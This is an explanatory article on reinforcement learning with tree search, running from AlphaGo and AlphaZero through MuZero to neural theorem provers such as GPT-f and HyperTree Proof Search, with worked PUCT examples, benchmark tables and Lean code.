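# Reinforcement learning with search for theorem proving and program discovery: from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, FunSearch and their successors

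## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero combine neural networks with tree search

In reinforcement learning with search, a program explores many possible sequences of actions, learns from their outcomes, and uses what it has learned to explore better next time. The best-known examples are AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built to play board games. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting with only the rules.

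Both programs use a policy network, which gives a probability to each possible next move, and a value network, which estimates how well the game will turn out from a given position. A tree search uses both networks to look ahead. AlphaZero also trains the networks on the results of its own searches, and the better networks make the next searches stronger. Researchers have since used all or part of AlphaZero's method to search for formal mathematical proofs, as in HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof, and for algorithms, as in AlphaTensor and AlphaDev. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve drop the policy and value networks and have a language model rewrite programs instead.

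### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error with a number as feedback. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which in Go means the stones on the board and whose turn it is. An *action* is something the program can do in that state, which in Go is a legal move. The *reward* is the numerical feedback. In Go it is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A *policy* assigns a probability to every action in every state. The *value* of a state is the average reward expected if play continues from there under a given policy. A value of 0.2 in Go therefore means winning 60% of the time and losing 40%.

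Every Go position has a definite value under perfect play, and in principle a computer could find it by following each line of play to the end. The number of lines is roughly $b^d$, where $b$ is the number of legal moves in a typical position and $d$ is the length of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives $b \approx 35$ and $d \approx 80$ for chess, and $b \approx 250$ and $d \approx 150$ for Go. That makes about $10^{123}$ lines for chess and $10^{360}$ for Go, far too many for any machine to enumerate. AlphaGo reduces both the depth and the breadth of the search. Its value network estimates the result from a position partway down a line, so the program can stop there. Its policy network gives each move a probability, so the program can spend its time on the few most likely moves.

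### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) combines the two networks. It grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position and explores promising branches more. Each edge leads from a state $s$ by a move $a$ to the next position, and stores three numbers: the prior $P(s,a)$, the policy network's probability for the move; the visit count $N(s,a)$; and the mean value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions the search has evaluated after that move. The tree grows one *simulation* at a time, and AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move in training.

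Each simulation has four stages. In selection, the program starts at the root and picks moves until it reaches a leaf, a position that is not yet in the tree. In expansion, it adds the leaf to the tree and runs the network on it once to get a prior for each legal move. The same network pass gives the evaluation, a single number $v$ for how good the leaf is. In backup, the program goes back up the path, adding one to $N$ on every edge and updating $Q$ to the new average. It flips the sign of $v$ at alternate levels because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

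Everything turns on the rule for selection. AlphaGo and its successors use PUCT, which picks the move with the largest sum of value and bonus:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The bonus is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries that move and grows slowly whenever the search tries a different one.

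Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, every leaf below A evaluates to 0.1, every leaf below B to 0.2 and every leaf below C to 0.5. C is therefore the best move, although the policy network gives it the lowest prior. The constant $c$ is 1. An unvisited move has a $Q$ of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. The bonus is zero for all three moves until one of them has a visit, so this example breaks the tie by sending the first simulation to A, the move with the highest prior. PUCT determines the later choices.

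| Simulations so far | A (prior 0.6) | B (prior 0.3) | C (prior 0.1) | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 visits: 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 | 2 visits: 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0 visits: 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | A |
| 14 | 8 visits: 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 | 6 visits: 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36 | 0 visits: 0 + 0.37 = 0.37 | C |
| 41 | 8 visits: 0.10 + 0.43 = 0.53 | 6 visits: 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47 | 27 visits: 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52 | A |

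The first fourteen simulations do not visit C, but its bonus slowly rises. The fifteenth visits C and evaluates it at 0.5, which raises its score to 0.69. The next 26 simulations also visit C. During that time A's bonus recovers enough that simulation 42 selects A again.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. In the example, that would be A after fourteen simulations and C after forty-one. The prior affects how soon the search first tries a move, which matters when the number of simulations is limited. If C's prior had been 0.01 instead of 0.1, its first visit would have come only after several hundred simulations. During training, AlphaGo Zero counters this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move may be tried.

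### Training the network on the search

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself. At each turn it runs a search from the current position and converts the root's visit counts into probabilities, which form a vector $\boldsymbol\pi$. It draws its move from those probabilities. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, seen from the side of the player to move. Every position in the game then becomes a training example made of the position, $\boldsymbol\pi$ and $z$. The network takes the position and produces its own move probabilities $\mathbf p$ and its own value $v$, and gradient descent adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

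$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log \mathbf p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when $\mathbf p$ equals $\boldsymbol\pi$. The last keeps the weights small, and its $c$ differs from the one in PUCT. In the example, the visit counts after 41 simulations give $\boldsymbol\pi$ = (0.195, 0.146, 0.659), while the network's probabilities were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The cross-entropy is 1.79, and training can reduce it to 0.88 by moving the network's probabilities to match $\boldsymbol\pi$. The next time a similar position comes up, the search will try C almost at once and can use its simulations further down the tree.

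The search's output is a better training target than the network's own move probabilities, which come from a single pass through its weights. The search starts with those probabilities, but it also applies the exact rules of the game many moves deep and averages hundreds of value estimates from positions closer to the end. The AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. The fully trained network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move with no lookahead, and 5,185 with search. The network has something to learn from the search as long as such a gap exists.

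Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and named it expert iteration. A slow but strong tree search serves as the expert, and a neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate it. The network can then choose moves quickly, even in new positions. The improved network guides the next round of search, and the cycle repeats. They tested the method on 9×9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board.

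In one experiment, they trained one network to predict the single move that the search had chosen, and another to predict the whole distribution of visits. The two predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively, but the network trained on visit distributions played 50 ± 13 Elo points better. They attribute this to how the targets penalise errors. The visit distribution penalises confusing two nearly equal moves only lightly and a blunder heavily, while a single-move target penalises both equally.

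They also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that plays games without lookahead and raises the probability of the moves that led to wins. REINFORCE learns only from the final result, so it reinforces a bad move in a won game as much as a good one. With identical network architectures and the same starting weights, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and varied little from run to run. The final Hex player won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion program, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. These results come only from Hex on a small board, but they isolate the effect of the training signal more cleanly than the much bigger Go experiments do.

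A later theoretical result helps explain why visit counts work. According to *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), the distribution of visits in AlphaZero's search approximates the solution to an explicit optimisation problem, in which a new policy has to score well on the estimated values while staying close to the prior. The search is therefore closely related to the regularised policy updates in other reinforcement-learning algorithms. It does not guarantee improvement, because errors in the value estimates also distort the visit counts. The real game results $z$ correct the value network over time, and a domain without a reliable $z$ would lose that correction.

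### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The 2016 version of AlphaGo did not yet have this loop. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on unseen positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. The team then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself with a REINFORCE-style update, and the improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, they trained a value network on games that the improved policy played against itself. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a value network trained on complete games memorised the outcomes. To prevent this, the team used a new set of 30 million positions, each from a different game.

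AlphaGo evaluated each leaf by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, a quick game played to the end by a much simpler policy. This policy took 2 microseconds per move, while the full network took 3 milliseconds. A version using only the value network outplayed every other Go program, but the version that averaged both evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

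In those experiments, the search worked better with the network trained on human moves than with the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. A search needs variety in its priors, and visit counts are one way to keep it because they spread over several moves.

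AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and learned only from self-play, starting from random weights and using the training loop described above. It also merged the two networks into one with two outputs and removed the rollouts, so the network alone evaluated each leaf. The table compares the versions. TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's own chips for neural networks, and GPUs are the graphics chips most laboratories use.

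| Program | Learned from | Evaluated leaves with | Hardware in play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | Value network and rollouts | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui, European champion |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | Value network and rollouts | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games to start, then the search-based loop | Network and rollouts | 4 TPUs | 60–0 online against top professionals |
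| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | Network only | 4 TPUs | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee; 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The version of AlphaGo Zero that beat AlphaGo Lee trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself with 1,600 simulations per move. The version that beat AlphaGo Master had a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee can't be attributed solely to learning without human games, because several other things changed at once. When Silver and colleagues compared architectures on the same data, switching to a residual network, a more modern design, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared Zero's architecture and algorithm but differed in its human starting data, handcrafted input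 features and use of rollouts. Zero won 89 of 100 games against it. The team also trained a copy of Zero's network on human games alone. This copy predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

AlphaZero then removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, but AlphaZero estimates the expected result, because chess and shogi allow draws. AlphaGo Zero also rotated and reflected the Go board to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero does not do this, because pawns move only forward. AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate games only after it beat the old one by a margin of 55% in a test match, whereas AlphaZero updates a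 single network continuously without a test. AlphaZero used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of exploration noise.

Most of the computation went into playing games. In the AlphaZero preprint, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the self-play games, while 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network on them. The chess run produced 44 million games in nine hours, and the shogi run produced 24 million in twelve. Anthony and colleagues had found the same imbalance on a much smaller scale with their Hex player, because tree search is orders of magnitude slower than the network updates that learn from it. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their player.

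In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine. In the preprint, it won 28 of 100 games at one minute per move and drew the other 72. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final article by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a better test of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move and Stockfish on the kind of hardware it uses in the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It won a smaller share of games than in the preprint, as one would expect against an opponent with more time. AlphaZero also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, in 91.2% of games, and AlphaGo Zero in 61%.

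AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which carries the single best or worst evaluation up to the root, and so also carries up the largest error. MCTS averages many evaluations, which Silver and colleagues suggest in the preprint tends to cancel out a neural network's errors.

The word "general" in the article's title describes the learning algorithm. DeepMind used the same algorithm for three games but trained a separate network for each, and nothing learned in one game carried over to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well.

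### Searching when the moves are too many to list

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaces the rules with a learned model that predicts rewards, moves and values for imagined sequences of actions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

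MuZero, like AlphaZero, still assumes that the program can list every action. PUCT compares all legal moves at each node, so the network must output a probability for each. That works for Go, which has 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass), and for chess and shogi, where AlphaZero uses 4,672 and 11,259 move codes. It fails for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle and for sentences, where the number of possible actions has no useful bound.

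Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, solved this with a variant called Sampled MuZero. At each node the program draws $K$ actions from some proposal distribution $\beta$ and searches over those alone. The difficulty is that sampling distorts the picture. Suppose that $\beta$ is the policy itself. Likely actions then turn up in the sample more often, and if the search also gives them their full prior, it counts the same preference twice. The remedy is to reweight the prior by the ratio of how often an action came up to how often one would expect it to:

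$$\hat P(s,a) = \frac{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\,P(s,a)$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the share of the $K$ draws that picked $a$. When $\beta$ equals $P$, they cancel and the corrected prior is that share. For example, an action drawn five times out of twenty gets 0.25. Hubert and colleagues proved that, as $K$ grows, the improved policy computed from samples converges to the one that a search over all actions would give. The variance of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, so using four times as many samples halves the typical error.

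They tried it on simulated robot control and on Go, where all legal moves can be listed, so the effect of sampling can be measured. Performance stayed high even when the search considered only a small fraction of the legal moves. However, the convergence result concerns large $K$. In practice, a sample of ordinary size will miss any action to which the proposal gives almost no probability. AlphaZero with the full list of moves eventually visits a neglected move, as it did with C in the example, but a sampled search cannot visit a move that was never sampled.

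### What Go supplies

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge that one would have to replace to make the program learn a different game: the rules for moving and scoring, the legal moves in each position, and the grid shape of the board and its symmetries. This short list may contain more than it appears to, so it helps to separately consider four of the things that Go provides.

1. Exact rules. The program can compute the position after any move, instantly and without error, millions of times over.
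2. A finite move list. The network can output a number for every move, and the search can be sure that the best move is somewhere in its tree.
3. A clear result. Every game ends, since AlphaGo Zero stops it after 722 moves at the latest, and a simple count then names a winner.
4. An opponent of matching strength. In self-play the other side is always exactly as good as the program.

Self-play gives the program a signal to learn from at the start of training, because even two players choosing moves at random produce a winner every time. As the program improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games close enough for the results to be informative without anyone having to supply a graded series of exercises.

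### Two other kinds of problem

Researchers also tried the method on two kinds of task that looked similar enough to games. Both have a *checker*, a program that automatically tests whether a result is correct or measures how good it is.

One is formal proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which theorems and their proofs are code that a computer can verify. The theorem below states that if $p$ and $q$ both hold, then $q$ and $p$ both hold, and the three lines after `by` prove it.

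```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

Lean keeps a *proof state*, which lists the *goals* still to be proved and the facts available for proving them. The proof starts with one goal, `q ∧ p`, and one useful fact, `h`. Each line of the proof is a *tactic*, a command that transforms or closes a goal. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, first `q` and then `p`. The line `exact h.2` closes the goal `q` with the second half of `h`, and `exact h.1` closes the goal `p` with the first half. Once no goals remain, the tactics have built a full formal proof, which Lean passes to its *kernel*, a small program that checks each logical step. If `h.1` and `h.2` were swapped, Lean would reject the proof.

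Theorem proving closely parallels a board game, with the proof state as the position and a tactic as a move. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an open system that runs an AlphaZero-style search inside Lean, uses PUCT with priors from a language model that writes tactics and a value that estimates how many steps of proof remain. The kernel matters because a search can mark a theorem as solved when a tactic has only put off an obligation instead of meeting it. REAP therefore replays the winning tactics from the start and has Lean check the finished proof independently.

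Lean supplies exact rules and checks proofs more strictly than any referee, but it has no finite list of moves. A tactic is a piece of text that can contain a formula of any length, so a prover has to sample tactics, much as Sampled MuZero samples actions, and run each one to find out whether it is legal. The tree also differs in shape from a game tree. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but if that tactic splits the goal into several, the prover must prove all of them. AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover for Lean, modifies the search to handle both differences.

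The result is also less clear than in Go. A finished proof settles the matter, but a failed search might mean that the theorem is false, or that it is true and the prover was one step short. A prover also has no opponent. Even random moves in Go produce a winner, but random tactics prove almost nothing, so a prover that started from random weights would have almost no successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues instead took an existing language model, trained it further on Lean code and on steps from human-written proofs, and only then let it learn from its own searches on about 25,000 competition problems they had collected. Unlike in Go, someone has to supply the prover with theorems that are hard enough to teach it something and easy enough for it to prove.

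The other kind of task is the search for a construction: a mathematical object, or an algorithm, that does better than the known ones by some measure. Here the checker is an ordinary scoring program. Suppose one wants as many whole numbers as possible from a given range with no three of them equally spaced. A few lines of Python can score any candidate:

```python
def score(s):
    for a in s:
        for b in s:
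            if a < b and (a + b) / 2 in s:
                return 0
    return len(s)
```

The set {1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14} scores 8. Adding 3 drops the score to 0 because 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe a similar setup for disproving conjectures in graph theory. The program changes a graph one edge at a time, and the score measures how far the graph violates the inequality that the conjecture claims for all graphs. A single graph that violates the inequality refutes the conjecture.

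Such a score makes it possible to improve a poor answer bit by bit, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. But a won game is the best possible result, while a score of 8 doesn't show whether 9 is possible, so a value network has no fixed maximum to aim at. The score can also be unhelpfully flat. Any set with a single flaw gets 0 here, however close it is to a record.

A search for a mathematical object, such as a set of numbers, also has no predefined moves. Someone has to decide what counts as a step, such as adding a number, swapping two, or writing a program that generates the whole set. That choice affects what the search can find. AlphaTensor defines its moves by treating the search for matrix-multiplication algorithms as a single-player game.

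Searching for a construction, like searching for a proof, involves no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. It also requires only one good answer, so a method that produces a million useless candidates and one record has succeeded. A Go program, by contrast, has to play well from any position its opponent may steer it into, so most of AlphaZero's training goes into a network that is good everywhere.

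## Learned proof search before AlphaProof, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers adapted the AlphaZero method to formal proof one component at a time. They began with tree search, then trained provers on their own searches, used language models to write tactics, and found a partial substitute for self-play. HyperTree Proof Search, which Meta's AI laboratory published in 2022, combined all four.

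### Why a proof is not a two-player game

Unlike a Go program, a prover has to sample its moves, called tactics, gets a definite reward only for a finished proof, and has no opponent to set the difficulty. If every sampled tactic fails, the failures don't show where a better one might be. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) point out that a prover facing a statement far beyond its ability has no obvious way to produce easier statements to practise on first.

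The search also changes when a tactic splits a goal into subgoals. A Go program can concentrate on its opponent's likely replies, but a prover cannot neglect a subgoal that looks easy, because it may turn out to be impossible to prove. An *AND–OR tree* is the natural way to represent this search. Each goal is an OR node, which needs one successful tactic, and each tactic is an AND node, which needs a proof of every subgoal it leaves.

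### Searching the AND–OR tree

*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) used neural networks to search such a tree soon after AlphaGo appeared. The program worked in Metamath, a proof language with a single rule. To prove a goal, one picks a known theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses, with the same substitutions, become the new goals. Some variables appear only in the hypotheses, so the goal does not determine what to substitute for them, and the number of possible moves is infinite.

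Holophrasm used one network to estimate whether a goal was provable, one to rank the theorems worth applying, and one to write the missing substitutions. Its search was a variant of UCT, an older relative of PUCT, and added about one new tactic under a goal for every three visits. From a goal, the search followed the highest-scoring tactic, then moved to that tactic's least promising unproved subgoal and used the subgoal's value as the value of the whole tactic. AlphaProof also values a tactic by its hardest subgoal.

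Holophrasm proved 388 of 2,720 held-out theorems (14.3%), with each attempt limited to 10,000 passes through the search tree or five minutes. The successful searches needed a median of 17 passes, so searching longer seems to have added few proofs. Whalen trained the networks on human proofs and on wrong steps generated from them, so the program did not learn from its own searches.

### Learning from the prover's own searches

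Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, added that feedback to a connection prover called rlCoP. The program assumes that the conjecture is false and builds a tree of consequences until every branch contains a contradiction. Each move connects the current branch to one of the given statements or to something earlier on the branch, so the program can easily list the possible moves and give each a prior probability.

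The rest of the method closely follows AlphaZero. After 2,000 simulations the prover commits to one step and searches again from there. The policy learns from visit frequencies and the value from whether the attempt ended in a proof. Both are gradient-boosted decision trees over hand-designed features, because deep networks were slower and not clearly better on this data.

The team tested the parts separately on 2,003 problems from the Mizar library of formal mathematics, with a limit of 200,000 inference steps per problem. The baseline, mlCoP, is a conventional prover that tries short proofs before long ones.

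| Prover | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 434 |
| Tree search, no learning | 770 |
| mlCoP | 876 |
| Tree search with learned value only (best of 20 rounds) | 856 |
| Tree search with learned policy only (best of 20 rounds) | 1,087 |
| Tree search with both (after 20 rounds) | 1,235 |

The learned policy helped far more than the learned value, but using both worked better than using either alone. In these runs, rlCoP was tested on the same problems it had trained on. In a larger experiment with separate test problems, it proved 1,624 of 3,252, 42% more than mlCoP's 1,143. Kaliszyk and colleagues say published improvements in the field are typically 3 to 10%.

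Comparing the provers by number of inferences favours rlCoP, because consulting its learned models makes each inference about four times slower. But even with twenty times as many inferences, mlCoP proved only 1,034 problems on the smaller set.

Like AlphaZero, rlCoP trained its policy on the search trees of all its attempts, successful or not. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020), which describes a later system, reports that this adds a lot of noise and that training the policy only on successful attempts works significantly better.

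### Letting a language model write the tactics

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, returned to Metamath, where the number of possible moves is infinite. Their prover, GPT-f, replaces Holophrasm's separate theorem-ranking and substitution networks with a single language model that takes a goal and generates a whole proof step as text.

Their example is the goal 3 + 2 = 5. It can be proved with the theorem that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but applying the theorem requires a third term that does not appear in the goal. The human proof uses 4 + 1, which leaves the subgoals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second follows immediately from the definition of 5. Inventing such a term was hard for older provers, but a generative model can at least attempt it.

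GPT-f uses best-first search instead of MCTS, keeping a queue of open goals and always expanding the one ranked highest. At first it ranked each goal by the probabilities the model had given to the tactics leading to it. Polu and Sutskever then trained the same model to predict whether a goal would end up proved, and ranked each goal by the product of the predictions for it and its siblings, since a proof needs all of them. They ran the prover on its training theorems, added the proofs it found to the training data, labelled the goals it had visited as proved or unproved, and retrained.

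Two rounds of this raised the pass rate on validation theorems from 42.6% to 47.2%. Adding the new proofs without training a value function raised it only to 43.2%. Pretraining mattered more, as the same 700-million-parameter network reached 31.6% when trained on Metamath alone and 42.6% when first pretrained on web text, code and mathematical papers. The prover, which had about 38,000 library proofs to learn from, gained a great deal from human data, whereas AlphaGo Zero had trained without any.

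GPT-f proved 56.2% of held-out theorems, against 21.2% for the best earlier Metamath system. It had 32 attempts per theorem, each expanding up to 256 goals with 32 sampled tactics per goal. Each round of proof sampling for training took about 20,000 GPU-hours. GPT-f also found shorter versions of existing proofs, and the Metamath community accepted 23 of them into its library.

### miniF2F, a common test

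Results like these were hard to compare because each group tested on theorems held out from its own library. To provide a common test, *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) contains 488 competition and textbook problems written as formal statements, 244 for validation and 244 for testing. Each half has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 60 from the American competitions AMC and AIME, 130 from a collection of school exercises called MATH, and 34 that the team chose or wrote. Most of the problems are in algebra, number theory and inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in the proof languages of the time.

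The team reported scores as *pass@k*, the share of problems solved in at least one of *k* attempts. GPT-f solved 24.6% of the test problems at pass@1 in Lean but 1.3% in Metamath, with the same compute per problem. Lean's strong tactics probably explain most of the gap. For example, to prove that $ab \le 1$ whenever $a^2 + b^2 = 2$, the model wrote one line:

```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
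```

The tactic `nlinarith` searches for ways to combine known inequalities. Here the model supplied the necessary fact that $(a-b)^2 \ge 0$, and Lean did the algebra. In Metamath the same argument takes a very long chain of small steps. Lean's automation also solved 18.0% of the problems without a model, using a simple script that tried a fixed list of tactics in order.

A miniF2F problem can be easier than the competition problem it came from. When a competition asks for all numbers with some property, the formal statement usually contains the answer, and the prover only has to prove it right. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language statements of more than half of the problems, and published a corrected version. The early scores measure how often provers could find formal proofs, but they are a poor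 guide to how the provers would have done in a contest. Language-model provers now solve almost all of the benchmark, so it has little use left as a test.

### A curriculum in place of an opponent

Polu and colleagues addressed the lack of an opponent in theorem proving. They thought self-play mattered mainly because it provides a curriculum of steadily harder problems, and they asked whether a fixed collection of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, could also provide one.

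Their loop is expert iteration with best-first search as the expert. The model attempts every statement, and the team collects the successful searches, retrains the original model on everything found so far, and repeats. The model predicts how long a goal's proof will be, rather than only whether the goal is provable, by sorting goals into eleven bands from "no proof found" to "very short". The search prioritizes goals with short predicted proofs.

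They first tried this on about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics. Over eight rounds of retraining, pass@1 on unseen mathlib theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, the prover had generated more than 90% of its training data, and its proofs of the training theorems had shortened from an average of 4.8 steps to 4.0.

A cleaner test used 5,600 synthetic inequalities. A generator built them by composing well-known inequalities to a depth between 0 and 6, and greater depth made them harder. The model started with 100 proved examples at depth 1 and none at greater depths. With retraining, the prover eventually solved six of the 800 problems at depth 6, while a control that ran the same searches without retraining solved none. Retraining on solutions to easier problems evidently helped the prover find proofs that repeated search alone did not,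 although six is a small number.

To move towards competition problems, the team formalised 327 exercises by hand, mostly from training books for school contests. The prover solved 100 of them. The whole curriculum raised the prover's miniF2F test scores as follows.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round on mathlib | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Nine rounds on mathlib | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
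| Nine rounds on mathlib, inequalities and exercises | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

The added statements raised the pass@64 score by 1.4 percentage points, or three or four problems. The full training run took about 2,000 GPU-days on A100 GPUs. Polu and colleagues thought the prover's main weakness was that it could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

### HyperTree Proof Search

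GPT-f's best-first search can jump between unrelated partial proofs, and it does not revise its estimate for a goal as it explores the subgoals below it. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) returned to the search statistics of MCTS and adapted them to goals that split into several subgoals.

The search grows a *hypergraph*, a graph in which one edge can lead to several nodes at once. The nodes are goals, and each tactic is an edge from a goal to the set of subgoals it leaves, which is empty if the tactic closes the goal. A proof is a *hypertree* that starts from the theorem and contains one tactic for each of its goals and all the subgoals of each tactic, with every branch ending in an empty set. As in AlphaZero, the search stores a visit count $N$ and a total value $W$ for every tactic at every goal, and repeats three steps.

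- **Selection.** Starting from the theorem, the search picks a tactic by PUCT and then moves down into all of its subgoals at once, picking a tactic at each. It ends with a partial proof whose leaves are either solved or not yet expanded. Proving all the open leaves would prove the theorem.
- **Expansion.** For each open leaf, the policy network writes a batch of tactics and the proof assistant runs them. Those that work add new edges and subgoals. A goal counts as solved if some tactic closes it or leaves only solved subgoals, and as invalid if every tactic fails.
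- **Backup.** A solved leaf gets the value 1, an invalid one gets 0, and the value network estimates the others as a probability that the prover can solve them. Each parent goal then gets the product of the values of its subgoals:

$$v(g) = \prod_{c\,\in\,\text{subgoals}(g,t)} v(c)$$

The search adds $v(g)$ to $W(g,t)$ and 1 to $N(g,t)$, where $t$ is the tactic that the simulation chose at $g$. PUCT uses the average $W/N$ as the tactic's value.

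For example, suppose that $n \le m$ and the goal is to prove $n + k \le m + k$. The tactic `induction k` splits this into a base case, $n + 0 \le m + 0$, and an induction step, which assumes the inequality for $k$ and proves it for $k + 1$. If the value network gives the base case 0.9 and the step 0.4, induction has a value of 0.36, their product. Another tactic leaves a single goal rated 0.5. Suppose the policy network's priors are 0.7 for induction and 0.3 for the other tactic, the search has visited each once, and the PUCT constant is 1. Then induction scores $0.36 + 0.7 \times \sqrt{2}/2 = 0.85$ and the other tactic scores 0.71, so the search picks induction again.

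This simulation works on both subgoals together. In the base case, simplifying removes the zeros and leaves $n \le m$, which is given, so the value is 1. In the induction step, it cancels the extra 1 on each side, leaving $n + k \le m + k$, which is the induction hypothesis. If one of the sampled tactics uses the hypothesis, the theorem is proved. If none does, and the value network's estimate for the remaining goal is 0.8, the backed-up value is $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, and the average for induction rises to $(0.36 + 0.8)/2 = 0.58$.

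Holophrasm's rule would have given induction 0.4 at first, the value of its harder subgoal, so the two rules hardly differ here. They differ more when a tactic leaves many moderately hard subgoals. For five subgoals rated 0.8, the product is 0.33, but Holophrasm's rule still gives 0.8. The product is the right probability if the prover's successes on the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. When the subgoals all depend on the same trick, the product is too low.

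Proof search can follow every subgoal at once because most tactics leave only one or two, whereas following every reply at once would be infeasible in chess, where the opponent has dozens.

### Training while searching

HyperTree Proof Search also trains more continuously than the earlier provers. Hundreds of prover processes search for proofs while trainer processes update the networks, and the provers load the new weights every five minutes. Updating the provers every few hours, which is closer to expert iteration, gave slower progress and a lower final score.

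The networks learn from the searches. The value network is trained to predict 1 for solved goals, 0 for invalid ones, and the search's average value for unresolved goals with enough visits. In Equations, a small test language the team built for algebraic and trigonometric identities, setting all unresolved goals to 0, as GPT-f did, worked worse than using no value network.

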